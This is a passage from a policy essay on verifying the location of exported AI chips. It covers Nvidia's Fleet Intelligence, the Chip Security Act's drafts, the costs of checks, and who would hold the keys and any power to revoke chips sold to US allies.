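Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but "rudimentary" prototype that uses timing to check the location of the H100, a leading AI chip. It shows that at least some Hopper chips can take part in a location check, even though Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest them, so a later update might cover these older chips too. The prototype is weaker evidence that a worldwide system would work, because that system would have to handle hundreds of thousands of chips and many different networks.

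In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built its own location software and shown it privately to customers. According to TechInformed's summary, the software would estimate which country a chip was in, partly from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Customers would install it themselves if they chose to. Nvidia publicly presented the software as a tool for keeping data centres running efficiently, and stressed that it could only read data, not change how a chip operated.

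On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The requirement exempts American neoclouds but not allied ones, so it would presumably apply to the British company Nscale. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

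It is unclear how far the current tool checks a machine's location independently of the customer. Under Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers assign their machines to "compute zones", which can be data centres, states or countries, and a new machine appears as "Unassigned" until they do. The guide describes the integrity check but no timing test. Nvidia may run one on its own servers, as the Reuters report suggests. If it doesn't, an audit would combine strong evidence that the chip is genuine with the customer's own statement of its location. CSET would probably count that as an inventory management tool, one of the categories that failed its security test.

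Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Nvidia. That weakens the argument that remote checks can't work at scale, though it is less than half the number of chips Nvidia plans to supply to South Korea alone. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was modest about what the tool could achieve, telling the Senate Banking Committee that "No company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

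### What the checks would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same study, put the cost higher, at up to $1 million to develop the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of trusted servers. The lower estimate may be for a smaller network that only has to show that chips are outside restricted countries.

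Even the higher estimate, $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the value of the chips. It would buy about 370 H100s at their 2022 price. The figures from Epoch AI and Stanford given earlier imply that countries other than the United States and China have roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, so the servers would cost about $4 a year per H100-equivalent.

These sums leave out the cost of staff to follow up the results. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. A system that produced thousands of leads would be of limited use to an agency that could investigate only a few hundred. This may be partly why CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

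CSET also compared the cost-effectiveness of timing and physical inspections. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario.

That is a strong result, because with so many scenarios it is unlikely to depend on a single assumption, such as the cost of a server. But the researchers chose the range of assumptions, and there is no real system to check the model against. The result also only compares timing with inspections, so timing could do better in every scenario and still miss most of the diverted chips if smugglers adapted well.

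CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their shortcomings "have received insufficient attention to date". Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra expense could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much.

### How many diverted chips are there to find?

The value of any check depends on how many chips are in the wrong place. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The two figures may be closer than they look, because the first counts chips and the second counts each newer chip as more than one H100.

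Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the amount of smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling goes undetected. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 200,000 in the first case and a million in the second.

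An estimate could also be far off if it wrongly counts even one very large company as honest or as a smuggler. Kondi examined the ownership of one importer that had bought $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny. At the H100's 2022 price, that would be about 135,000 chips.

Nvidia played down smuggling in October 2026, calling it "a drop in the bucket" after reports of banned chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Huang sounded more concerned at the Senate hearing in December. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules.

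Part of this disagreement is about whether to compare the amount with the world's compute or with China's. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 4% of the world's AI compute, which a chip company might reasonably consider minor. Congress does not consider it minor because it is also about a third of all the compute in China.

Uncertainty about the amount of diversion makes it hard for allies to judge whether the checks are proportionate. If diversion is near the low end of the estimates, a few investigations of large resellers might stop much of it, and continuous checks on every buyer in Germany or Japan would add little. If it is near the high end, Washington has a better case for checking everyone and a stronger reason to restrict sales to countries that refuse.

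### Chips that are in transit, silent or rented out

A chip can answer a challenge only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing therefore can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. US authorities have covered some of this gap by secretly putting tracking devices in shipments, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), but only in selected shipments under investigation, including servers from Dell and Super Micro. For most chips, the first sign of diversion would be that they never reported from the data centre that ordered them, and a verifier would notice this only if it had a register of where each chip should be.

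Chips also go silent for innocent reasons. At the failure rate in the American study, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would fail each year. If thieves took another 100 and owners didn't report the failures, fewer than one in five silent chips would have been stolen. Silence is a reason to ask the owner what happened, and a fair system would need a way for owners to report repairs, storage and power cuts.

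An allied defence ministry or intelligence agency might keep its most sensitive computers off the internet, where a remote server couldn't challenge their chips. The options would be an inspection, a trusted server inside the secure building or an exemption. A government might find the first two hard to accept, and every exemption would leave the verifier with chips it couldn't account for.

The largest gap is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, which looks less convincing now that Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Its point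 about customers still holds, as the ByteDance deal in Norway showed.

Other methods can help identify customers. Avellar and Grunewald discuss closer checks on who owns a buyer, independent audits of those checks, comparisons of a customer's declared use with its normal business, and audits of how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer. They rate none of these methods above medium, and they rate the comparison with normal business low. Yet the US rule of November 2026 depends on knowing how much computing power goes to Chinese-owned customers. To establish this, auditors would have to examine the cloud company's customer records, which is considerably more intrusive than timing a reply from a chip.

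## What would the Chip Security Act require of chips sent to allies?

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 9 December 2026, but it was close to doing so. The Act would apply to data-centre AI chips going to any foreign country, including the closest US allies. Each chip would need a way to verify that nobody had diverted it to China or another embargoed country, and the Commerce Department would decide which methods were acceptable. Either a timed reply from the chip or an inspector's visit could be enough.

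### Progress through Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026, by voice vote according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a Super Micro co-founder over alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, which made the bill more urgent. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited technical help from the administration and feedback from industry.

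On 28 June Huizenga offered another revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The negotiated version, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that it contains the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to all three the week before. The House and Senate still had to vote, which the newspaper expected them to do within days, passing all three measures, and the president then had to sign. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove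 a similar measure from the defence bill.

Early press accounts of the December text only outline the Act. The South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that exported data-centre AI chips would need a security mechanism for detecting diversion, and that the requirement could cover American chips bought by Korean companies. The June amendment describes the requirements in more detail, though the negotiators may have changed it, as they changed the MATCH Act.

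### From compulsory tracking to a choice of checks

The table compares the three earlier versions. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the first in *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses of the second. The third is the June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives. "Secretary" means the Secretary of Commerce.

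| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| Location verification | Compulsory | One option among several | One option among several |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory, on credible information that a chip is in the wrong place or hands, or that someone has tampered with it | Compulsory, when a check fails to clear a chip | Secretary may require them, when a check fails to clear a chip |
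| Further mechanisms later | Compulsory if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Secretary may require them | Secretary may require them |
| Central record of chips and users | Secretary may keep one | Secretary may keep one | Secretary may keep one |

Almost every change gave the Secretary more time or more discretion. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, which fits Huizenga's remark about industry feedback.

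The June amendment also narrows what the check has to establish. Under the 2025 bill, an exporter would have had to report a chip that was anywhere other than the location in its licence application. Under the amendment, the check only has to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary chooses. A chip that moved from Munich to Lyon would normally pass. A chip in Norway that a Chinese company was renting would also pass, because the requirement covers diversion of the hardware and not remote access to it.

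The newer versions may cover more sales to close allies, though. The 2025 reporting duty applied to people who had received "a license or other authorization", and a German or Japanese buyer ordinarily needs no licence, so it might not have covered many sales to those countries. The June amendment ties any reporting to the checks, which every covered chip would need whether or not anyone had applied for a licence.

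### Which chips and which sales

The June amendment covers the AI chips and computers already on the US control list, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" products. It applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres. An H100 would need a mechanism, for example, but ordinary processors and the chips that route traffic through a network would not.

The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. It could therefore apply to a German company that sold used servers to another German company. It would not apply to a chip that stayed with the same owner for the same use, even after the deadline.

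The enforcement powers are less clearly limited to new sales. The Secretary could verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that "has been exported" and keep a record of its location and current user. "Has been exported" could include chips delivered before the Act. An ally could argue that the power applies only "in carrying out" the new requirement, which does not cover older chips unless they move. The text doesn't settle the question, which matters to every ally that already has a large stock of chips.

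To maintain the record, the Secretary could demand information from anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or guarding chips that are being exported. The 2025 bill limited such demands to holders of a licence or other authorisation. Rehman would make the record compulsory, because it could help governments verify a future treaty on AI. An allied defence ministry might well prefer not to have its chips recorded.

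It is also unclear who would have to provide the mechanism. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the duty would fall on chip manufacturers. The June amendment leaves the Secretary to clarify this after public comment, but does not direct the Secretary to impose the duty on companies that only fabricate chips. The duty would probably fall on Nvidia and AMD but not on TSMC. Server makers and foreign data-centre operators can't yet be sure whether it would apply to them.

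### What counts as a chip security mechanism

The definition in the June amendment lists four kinds of mechanism:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
- Periodic statements by a company that it can account for all the chips.
- Location verification that times a chip's reply to a trusted server.
- Any other method that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

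The bill uses "attestation" to mean the company's statement, which is a declaration by people, whereas engineers use the word to mean a signed statement produced by a chip. An ally could therefore satisfy the Act without chip attestation if the Secretary accepted audits.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits do not have to be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The objection is reasonable because inspectors can catch a missing chip only if the owner has no time to borrow a replacement. But allied governments would find random visits to sensitive sites harder to accept than visits with several weeks' notice.

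The option of a company statement favours American firms. A company headquartered in the United States, or one of its subsidiaries, could give the statement if it certified that it kept secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal. A foreign company would first have to persuade the Secretary that it was reliable. The condition about continuous control also mentions only American companies, so read literally it might prevent a French cloud company from using this option unless an American company controlled the chips. That reading would make the provision for reliable foreign companies almost useless, so the wording may be a drafting mistake.

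The result would resemble the Diffusion Rule's terms for validated end users and the November 2026 exclusion for American-owned data centres. Perhaps Microsoft could vouch for its own chips in Frankfurt, while a nearby German competitor would have to admit auditors or answer pings.

The Secretary, not the buyer or its government, would decide which mechanisms were acceptable. Requirements could vary "by geographical region and by party", depending on US security interests, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. For example, chips in Japan might need annual inventories while those in Malaysia needed continuous location checks. Two companies in Tokyo might face different rules because one had Chinese customers. A later Secretary could also tighten the terms for one ally without asking Congress.

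### The deadlines

The June amendment would give the Commerce Department 210 days from enactment to assess possible mechanisms, estimate their costs and report its recommendations to Congress. The department would have to propose regulations within 270 days of enactment and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027, the proposed rule in late September and the final rule at the end of the year.

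The Secretary would have to require mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations of the 210-day report. If the report concluded that location checks were unreliable or too expensive, the final rule could rely on audits and company statements instead.

The first requirement would also have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law, and the amendment does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Compliance in the first few years would therefore probably rely on software and inspections rather than redesigned chips.

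The Secretary would then have to assess possible improvements within two years of enactment and again in each of the following three years. The Secretary could require new mechanisms up to two years after completing an assessment. Assuming the same signing date, the first improvements might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman considers these periods far too long, given how quickly AI is advancing, and wants the Commerce Department to act well before the deadlines. A ministry planning a data centre has a different problem, because replacement chips it orders in 2030 could face different requirements on delivery from the chips it orders in 2027.

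### When a check fails

The 2025 reporting duty applied when an exporter had credible information that something was wrong. Both 2026 versions would instead require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip, which could happen because of a broken network card or a long power cut. The owner would have a "reasonable time", set by the Secretary, to investigate or repair the mechanism before anyone had to report.

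Some chips break every week in a large data centre, so the rule could produce many reports about honest owners. Few reports would reach BIS if owners had a month to account for a chip that stopped responding, but with a two-day limit, BIS could receive a steady stream of reports about an allied company that was only waiting for spare parts.

The March version would have made these reports compulsory, but under the June amendment the final rule "may include" them. If the rule left them out, an allied company might only have to keep its own records of failed checks. If the Secretary did require reports, failing to make one would violate the Export Control Reform Act, with the same heavy fines and possible prison terms that the MATCH Act would use.

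### Workload checks, privacy and disabling chips

The 2025 bill would have required the Secretary to study two methods that went well beyond location verification. One was "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computation a chip is doing. The other was changing how illicitly acquired chips function. The June amendment mentions neither, but it still requires the Secretary to examine any other appropriate method of preventing "unauthorized use", which is broad enough to include both.

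The proposed rule would have to explain how the requirements apply in countries with data-protection laws or laws that keep data within their borders, and provide "flexibility" if those laws called for a different approach. This is probably the most useful clause for the EU, but it does not give European law priority over the American requirement. When developing later mechanisms, the Secretary would also have to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

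The Act would not order the Secretary to require kill switches, but it would not forbid the Secretary from requiring them either. It provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The next clauses preserve the Secretary's other powers under export control law. An ally that wanted an assurance that nobody would switch off its chips would need stronger wording, such as "the Secretary may not require".

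### What allies would get

The requirement exempts only the United States, so it would apply to chips sent to allies. The lack of an exemption for allies looks deliberate, or at least avoidable, because a companion amendment on chip exports, offered in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as Huizenga's, defines "allied country" by reference to an existing BIS list. Huizenga's amendment has no such term. The Secretary could use the power to vary requirements to set lighter ones for allies, but a company in an allied country would have no right to them.

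The Act allows a waiver, but it would be hard to use for an ally's benefit. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with US national security, and that other export control powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips. Diplomatic objections from Germany or South Korea would not meet these conditions. The Secretary would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

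Allies would have little formal say in the rules. The Secretary would have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the public, and seek views from chip companies, technical experts and academics. The Secretary would not have to consult foreign governments, though they could comment like anyone else or work through the State Department. They would have about three months between the deadlines for the proposed and final rules. A dissatisfied ally or company would have limited legal options, because the amendment applies a section of the 2018 Act that exempts export control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal rules in court.

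The original bill suggested, in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" passage, that better security could lead to "streamlined and larger shipments" for more international partners. The June amendment omits that passage. It still requires the reports to Congress to include "any recommendations" for relaxing controls on countries that receive chips with security mechanisms, but the Secretary could have none.

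Any benefit would also go mainly to countries that face controls now. Singapore and Thailand could gain if verified chips no longer needed a licence. Japan and Germany already buy without one, so they would take on a new obligation in exchange for, at most, a lower chance of restrictions later. Lowering that chance may be worth something, given how close the Commerce Department came to requiring licences for sales to everyone in early 2026, but nothing in the Act guarantees that.

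### The dispute over feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has opposed the bill since 2025. In July of that year, it and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objecting to "burdensome" tracking requirements and asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that they warned the measures could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

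Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, gives a different account of what Nvidia believes. He told MIT Technology Review in November that when the safeguards came up in technical discussions, the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia would now find it hard to argue that such software cannot run on its recent chips.

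It is probably feasible for Nvidia to collect location data from customers who cooperate. But the Act requires "reliable verification", which also has to work against smugglers who are trying to deceive the system, and neither Foster's account nor Nvidia's announcement shows that it would. The industry's request for a review was therefore fair. The June amendment largely grants it through the 210-day assessment, but the review would take place after Congress had decided to require some kind of mechanism.

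Critics of the 2025 bill pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, far longer than the 180 days the bill allowed. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, answered that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. Researchers at IAPS estimated that implementation could take as little as six months. The one-year deadline and the clause on hardware changes have removed much of the objection about timing, except for older chips that can't take a suitable update.

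The cost estimates are further apart, partly because the two sides count different things. The IAPS estimates given earlier assume 100 to 500 trusted servers. Transformer notes that the H100 demonstration used Google's existing cloud servers, which suggests that the network could be cheaper. But the estimates leave out the cost of auditors to visit sites without a working ping and of legal advice for foreign buyers. Those costs would probably fall heavily on data-centre operators, including those in allied countries. If the industry is right that location checks are infeasible, the Act would still require a mechanism. Audits would be the obvious substitute, so the industry's foreign customers could face more inspections.

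The groups making these claims also have their own interests. Chipmakers want to avoid costs and protect their sales. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI and, as the article discloses, donates to the centre that publishes Transformer. Companies that sell verification software would gain customers from a mandate, so an ally should want independent tests before relying on their assurances.

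Nvidia's deeper concern is that foreign customers will not trust tracked chips. Governments that regarded American chips as surveillance devices might switch to Huawei, and the United States could then track only a shrinking share of the market. Treaty allies seem unlikely to switch in the next few years because Huawei's chips have drawbacks. While demand for AI chips exceeds supply, other buyers would also take most of the American chips that an ally refused. The longer-term danger to Nvidia is that the checks might lead allied governments to spend more on domestic chips and, a decade from now, no longer need Nvidia's for routine work.

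Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment raised a different doubt in 2025, arguing that location verification makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, which might not last. The December defence bill partly addresses this concern by blocking sales of the most powerful chips to China. But Busan Ilbo reports that it would still allow some sales of less powerful controlled chips, capped at half the quantity supplied to American customers. A German hospital could therefore have to prove that its chips had not reached China while the manufacturer was legally selling the same model there.

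## Who would hold the keys, the data and the power to switch chips off?

When a German hospital proves where its chips are, it gives someone information about them but not necessarily control over them. Public debate about chip tracking often confuses the two. When Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, Al Jazeera's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) described it as a tool for verifying the chips' users, whereas Nvidia describes it as a tool for verifying the chips.

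There are four separate powers over a chip: seeing where it is, judging whether its attestation response is acceptable, seeing what it computes, and revoking it, which means withdrawing permission, updates or function after delivery.

### Who would hold each power

Who would hold the keys, the data and the power to switch chips off depends largely on who runs the verifier, the server that checks the chip's signed responses. Only Nvidia now runs one on a large scale, so the other three columns are inferred from how attestation works.

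| Power | Nvidia runs the verifier | The US government runs it | An allied agency runs it | Several parties must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing where a chip is | Nvidia, and BIS through audits | BIS | The agency, which decides what to pass on | Each party, or all of them as a bare yes or no |
| Judging its answer | Nvidia | BIS, using Nvidia's list of approved firmware | The agency, using Nvidia's list | An agreed number of the parties |
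| Seeing what it computes | Nvidia sees how hard the chip is working, but not the data | BIS, as far as it requires reports | The agency, as far as national law allows | Nobody, beyond the claims all parties have agreed to check |
| Revoking it | Nvidia can withhold updates, but can't stop a running chip | The US government can order Nvidia to withhold updates, and could stop chips that needed a US licence to run | The agency, if chips need its licence; Nvidia can still withhold updates | Depends on how many signatures keep a chip running |

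Who judges the answer matters a great deal. If Nvidia dropped a firmware version from its approved list, every chip running that version would fail the next daily check, even though nothing in the data centre had changed. An allied agency with its own verifier could keep a copy of the old list and go on passing those chips, but Washington might not accept the result.

Nvidia has a limited view of the computing itself. It lists power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and faults among the things Fleet Intelligence monitors, and it has published the monitoring program's code, so customers can check what data is sent out. These measurements do not include the customer's model or files, but they may still indicate what the chips are being used for. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while a service for hospital staff is probably used less at night. Scher and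 Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be hard to classify a chip's work from signs such as power use if a government were trying to disguise it. It would be easier to classify the work of an ally that was not disguising it.

If a company holds these powers, its government can still gain access to them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that Fleet Intelligence records feed BIS audits, and the CLOUD Act gives US authorities another route to the data. The US government may also want a more direct role. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), committee chairman Tim Scott asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

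### From a location report to an off switch

In December 2025 Nvidia said that its chips had no feature that let the company "or a remote actor" disable them, according to Wccftech. Adding a stop command would achieve little, because a smuggler could block the message. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off switch is a licence that expires. The chip runs only while its licence is valid, and the authority disables it by refusing to renew.

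An operating licence of this kind is different from an export licence, and it needs several things that a location report does not:

- The chip must hold the licensing authority's public key, so that it can recognise a genuine licence.
- It needs a protected clock, or a counter of the work it has done, to know when the licence has run out.
- Its firmware must refuse to run without a licence, and the owner must not be able to reinstall an older version that lacks the check.
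- The hardware must resist an owner who has the chip on a workbench and a strong reason to remove the check.
- Someone must issue renewals for every chip, on time, for as long as the chip is in use.

There are also less obvious off switches. A chip could lock itself whenever it failed to get a quick reply from a trusted server. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever ran those servers could then shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages. Their own design could require a firmware update every three months or so, and block the chip if none arrived. This requirement would be for security, but whoever signed the updates could also stop the chip by withholding them.

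A duty to report would put in place part of the system needed to disable chips. Both need secret keys set in the factory, a register of chips and owners, and staff to follow up failures. Customers would also be used to running the supplier's software. Suppliers would still have to do the hardest engineering, which is the tamper protection and the firmware that stops a chip from running. I therefore expect reporting to reduce the administrative and political obstacles to disabling chips more than the technical ones.

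For chips already in the field, much would depend on whether a firmware update could add the licence check. An owner could refuse the update, but Nvidia could then drop the old firmware from its approved list. The owner's chips would fail attestation, and the failures might be reported to BIS. The owner would have to choose between accepting the licence check and risking its supply of new chips. Nobody has announced such a plan, but a reporting system could in this way help impose an off switch on chips sold without one.

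Representative Bill Foster wants to go further. He intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check before a chip could connect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. This is one lawmaker's plan, and Nvidia would probably fight it, although the company now supports location checks.

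### The kill-switch dispute of 2025

In the summer of 2025, after Washington had eased restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip had hidden access points (Kicevski, 2025, *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*). The summons does not show that the chip had a kill switch, and Beijing had its own reasons to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. But American officials were making statements that Beijing could cite. Taipei Times (2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, describing discussion of "software or physical changes you could make to the chips" for better location tracking.

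Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that Nvidia's chips had any of the three and argued that they never should. Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and a built-in kill switch would give attackers a single point from which to disable them. He compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

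Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, adds that an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in 1994 and that only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The example is a fair warning that mandatory access can fail both technically and commercially, but an operating licence would fail in different ways. Smugglers could keep their chips running if someone stole the licensing key, and an attack on the licensing server would stop honest customers' chips.

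Reber accepted monitoring if the software was optional and under the user's control, which is how Nvidia presented its monitoring service that December. Nvidia has kept its promise not to build a switch, as far as outsiders can tell, but foreign neoclouds now have less choice than Nvidia led them to expect.

### Would the checks make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would endanger the countries they are meant to protect. American and allied governments use the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where those governments keep their most sensitive computers. If the mechanism could also disable chips, the attacker might shut down a hospital or a power grid. Old chips would keep their flaws for years. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist writing for Tech Policy Press, also warns that tracking could "broadcast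 sensitive locations".

Designers of these systems answer that a signed reply reveals little and controls nothing. Petrie and colleagues expect that timing the reply would usually locate a chip only to within a country, and a chip could delay its reply to make the location even less precise. Aarne and Petrie (2025) add in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse. The technology does allow this, but under a legal mandate an ally that refused could lose its next shipment.

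Part of the critics' case against the 2025 bill is now weaker. The Center expected extra components and higher power consumption, but the location software that Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes is an update that uses security features already in the chip. Their worry about stolen data is more convincing. A register of every advanced chip, its location and its user would be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service, even if each signed reply revealed little. Attackers could also exploit the monitoring program, because a malicious update could let it do more than read data. Publishing the code helps customers notice such a change if they check each new version before installing it.

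The case against letting someone disable chips remotely is stronger than the case against having chips report their location, because a false revocation stops the machine from working, whereas a stolen location record may be embarrassing or dangerous but leaves it running.

### Military and intelligence computing

A timing record locates a chip more precisely when the server is close. A single record that places a chip somewhere in Poland would reveal almost nothing about a defence ministry to an outsider, but a reply within 0.1 milliseconds places the chip within 15 km of the server, which could be enough to identify a base. Allies near China and Russia need nearby servers for the check to work at all, so the countries with the most to fear from a leak would also produce the most revealing records.

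A series of records would reveal more than a single one. If 5,000 chips began responding from one district in March, someone reading the records could estimate the size of a new facility and when it opened. Utilisation figures might show that the ally's analysts were working overnight ahead of an operation. The ally may not mind Washington knowing this, but it would also have to trust the security of Nvidia's servers and of every agency with a copy of the records.

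Letting the chip estimate its own location could reduce the exposure. The chip would time replies from a trusted server without identifying itself, then sign only a statement that it was in an allowed area. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a military data centre could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only short, verifiable statements of compliance. Both ideas depend on tamper protection that current chips may not have.

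Revocation would be more serious. Suppose an ally's air force planned missions on chips with 90-day operating licences, and Washington stopped renewing them during a dispute. If the renewal dates were spread evenly, half the chips would stop within 45 days and the rest by day 90. The ally could not stockpile renewals unless the authority issued them in advance. A disconnected site would need someone to carry the licences in, and the authority could tell from the number requested how many chips the site had.

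Disputes of this kind can start over non-military issues. The suspension of Britain's technology deal, partly over food standards, did not affect any computers, but a similar disagreement could disable them if their chips were revocable.

### What fighter jets show about dependence

Allies have relied on American and French weapons for decades, and the F-35 fighter is the usual comparison. Its operators depend on the United States for software updates, spare parts and much of the data that the aircraft uses to recognise threats. In 2019 Washington expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and kept the jets already built for it. In early 2025 a rumour spread in Europe that Washington could switch the aircraft off remotely, but the Pentagon's F-35 office denied it and no public evidence supports it.

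India's French-made Rafale jets show another kind of dependence. According to *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026), France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French authorisation for substantial changes, including adding its own weapons. Withholding the code lets France limit changes to the jets but not ground them, so the Indian analysts Gupta quotes go too far when they call this buying a jet "without its brain".

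An ally with Nvidia chips is in a similar position to both. It can't rewrite the firmware, and it depends on the maker for updates and replacements. But a chip in a data centre needs less upkeep than a fighter and can keep working for years without its supplier. An expiring operating licence would end that independence and make the chip more dependent on its supplier than either aircraft appears to be.

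Gupta's closest example of a real switch is a service, the Starlink satellite network run by Elon Musk's company. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in Crimea because Musk had decided not to activate Starlink in the area. Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a service or makes it less accurate and can plausibly deny doing so. A chip's firmware could in principle do the same, so an ally would need to test its machines' performance as well as check that they were running.

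### Designs that both sides could trust

An ally wants assurance that nobody can secretly monitor its chips or shut them down, and Washington wants attestation reports that neither the ally nor a thief can fake. Several designs could partly satisfy both sides, but they are at very different stages of development.

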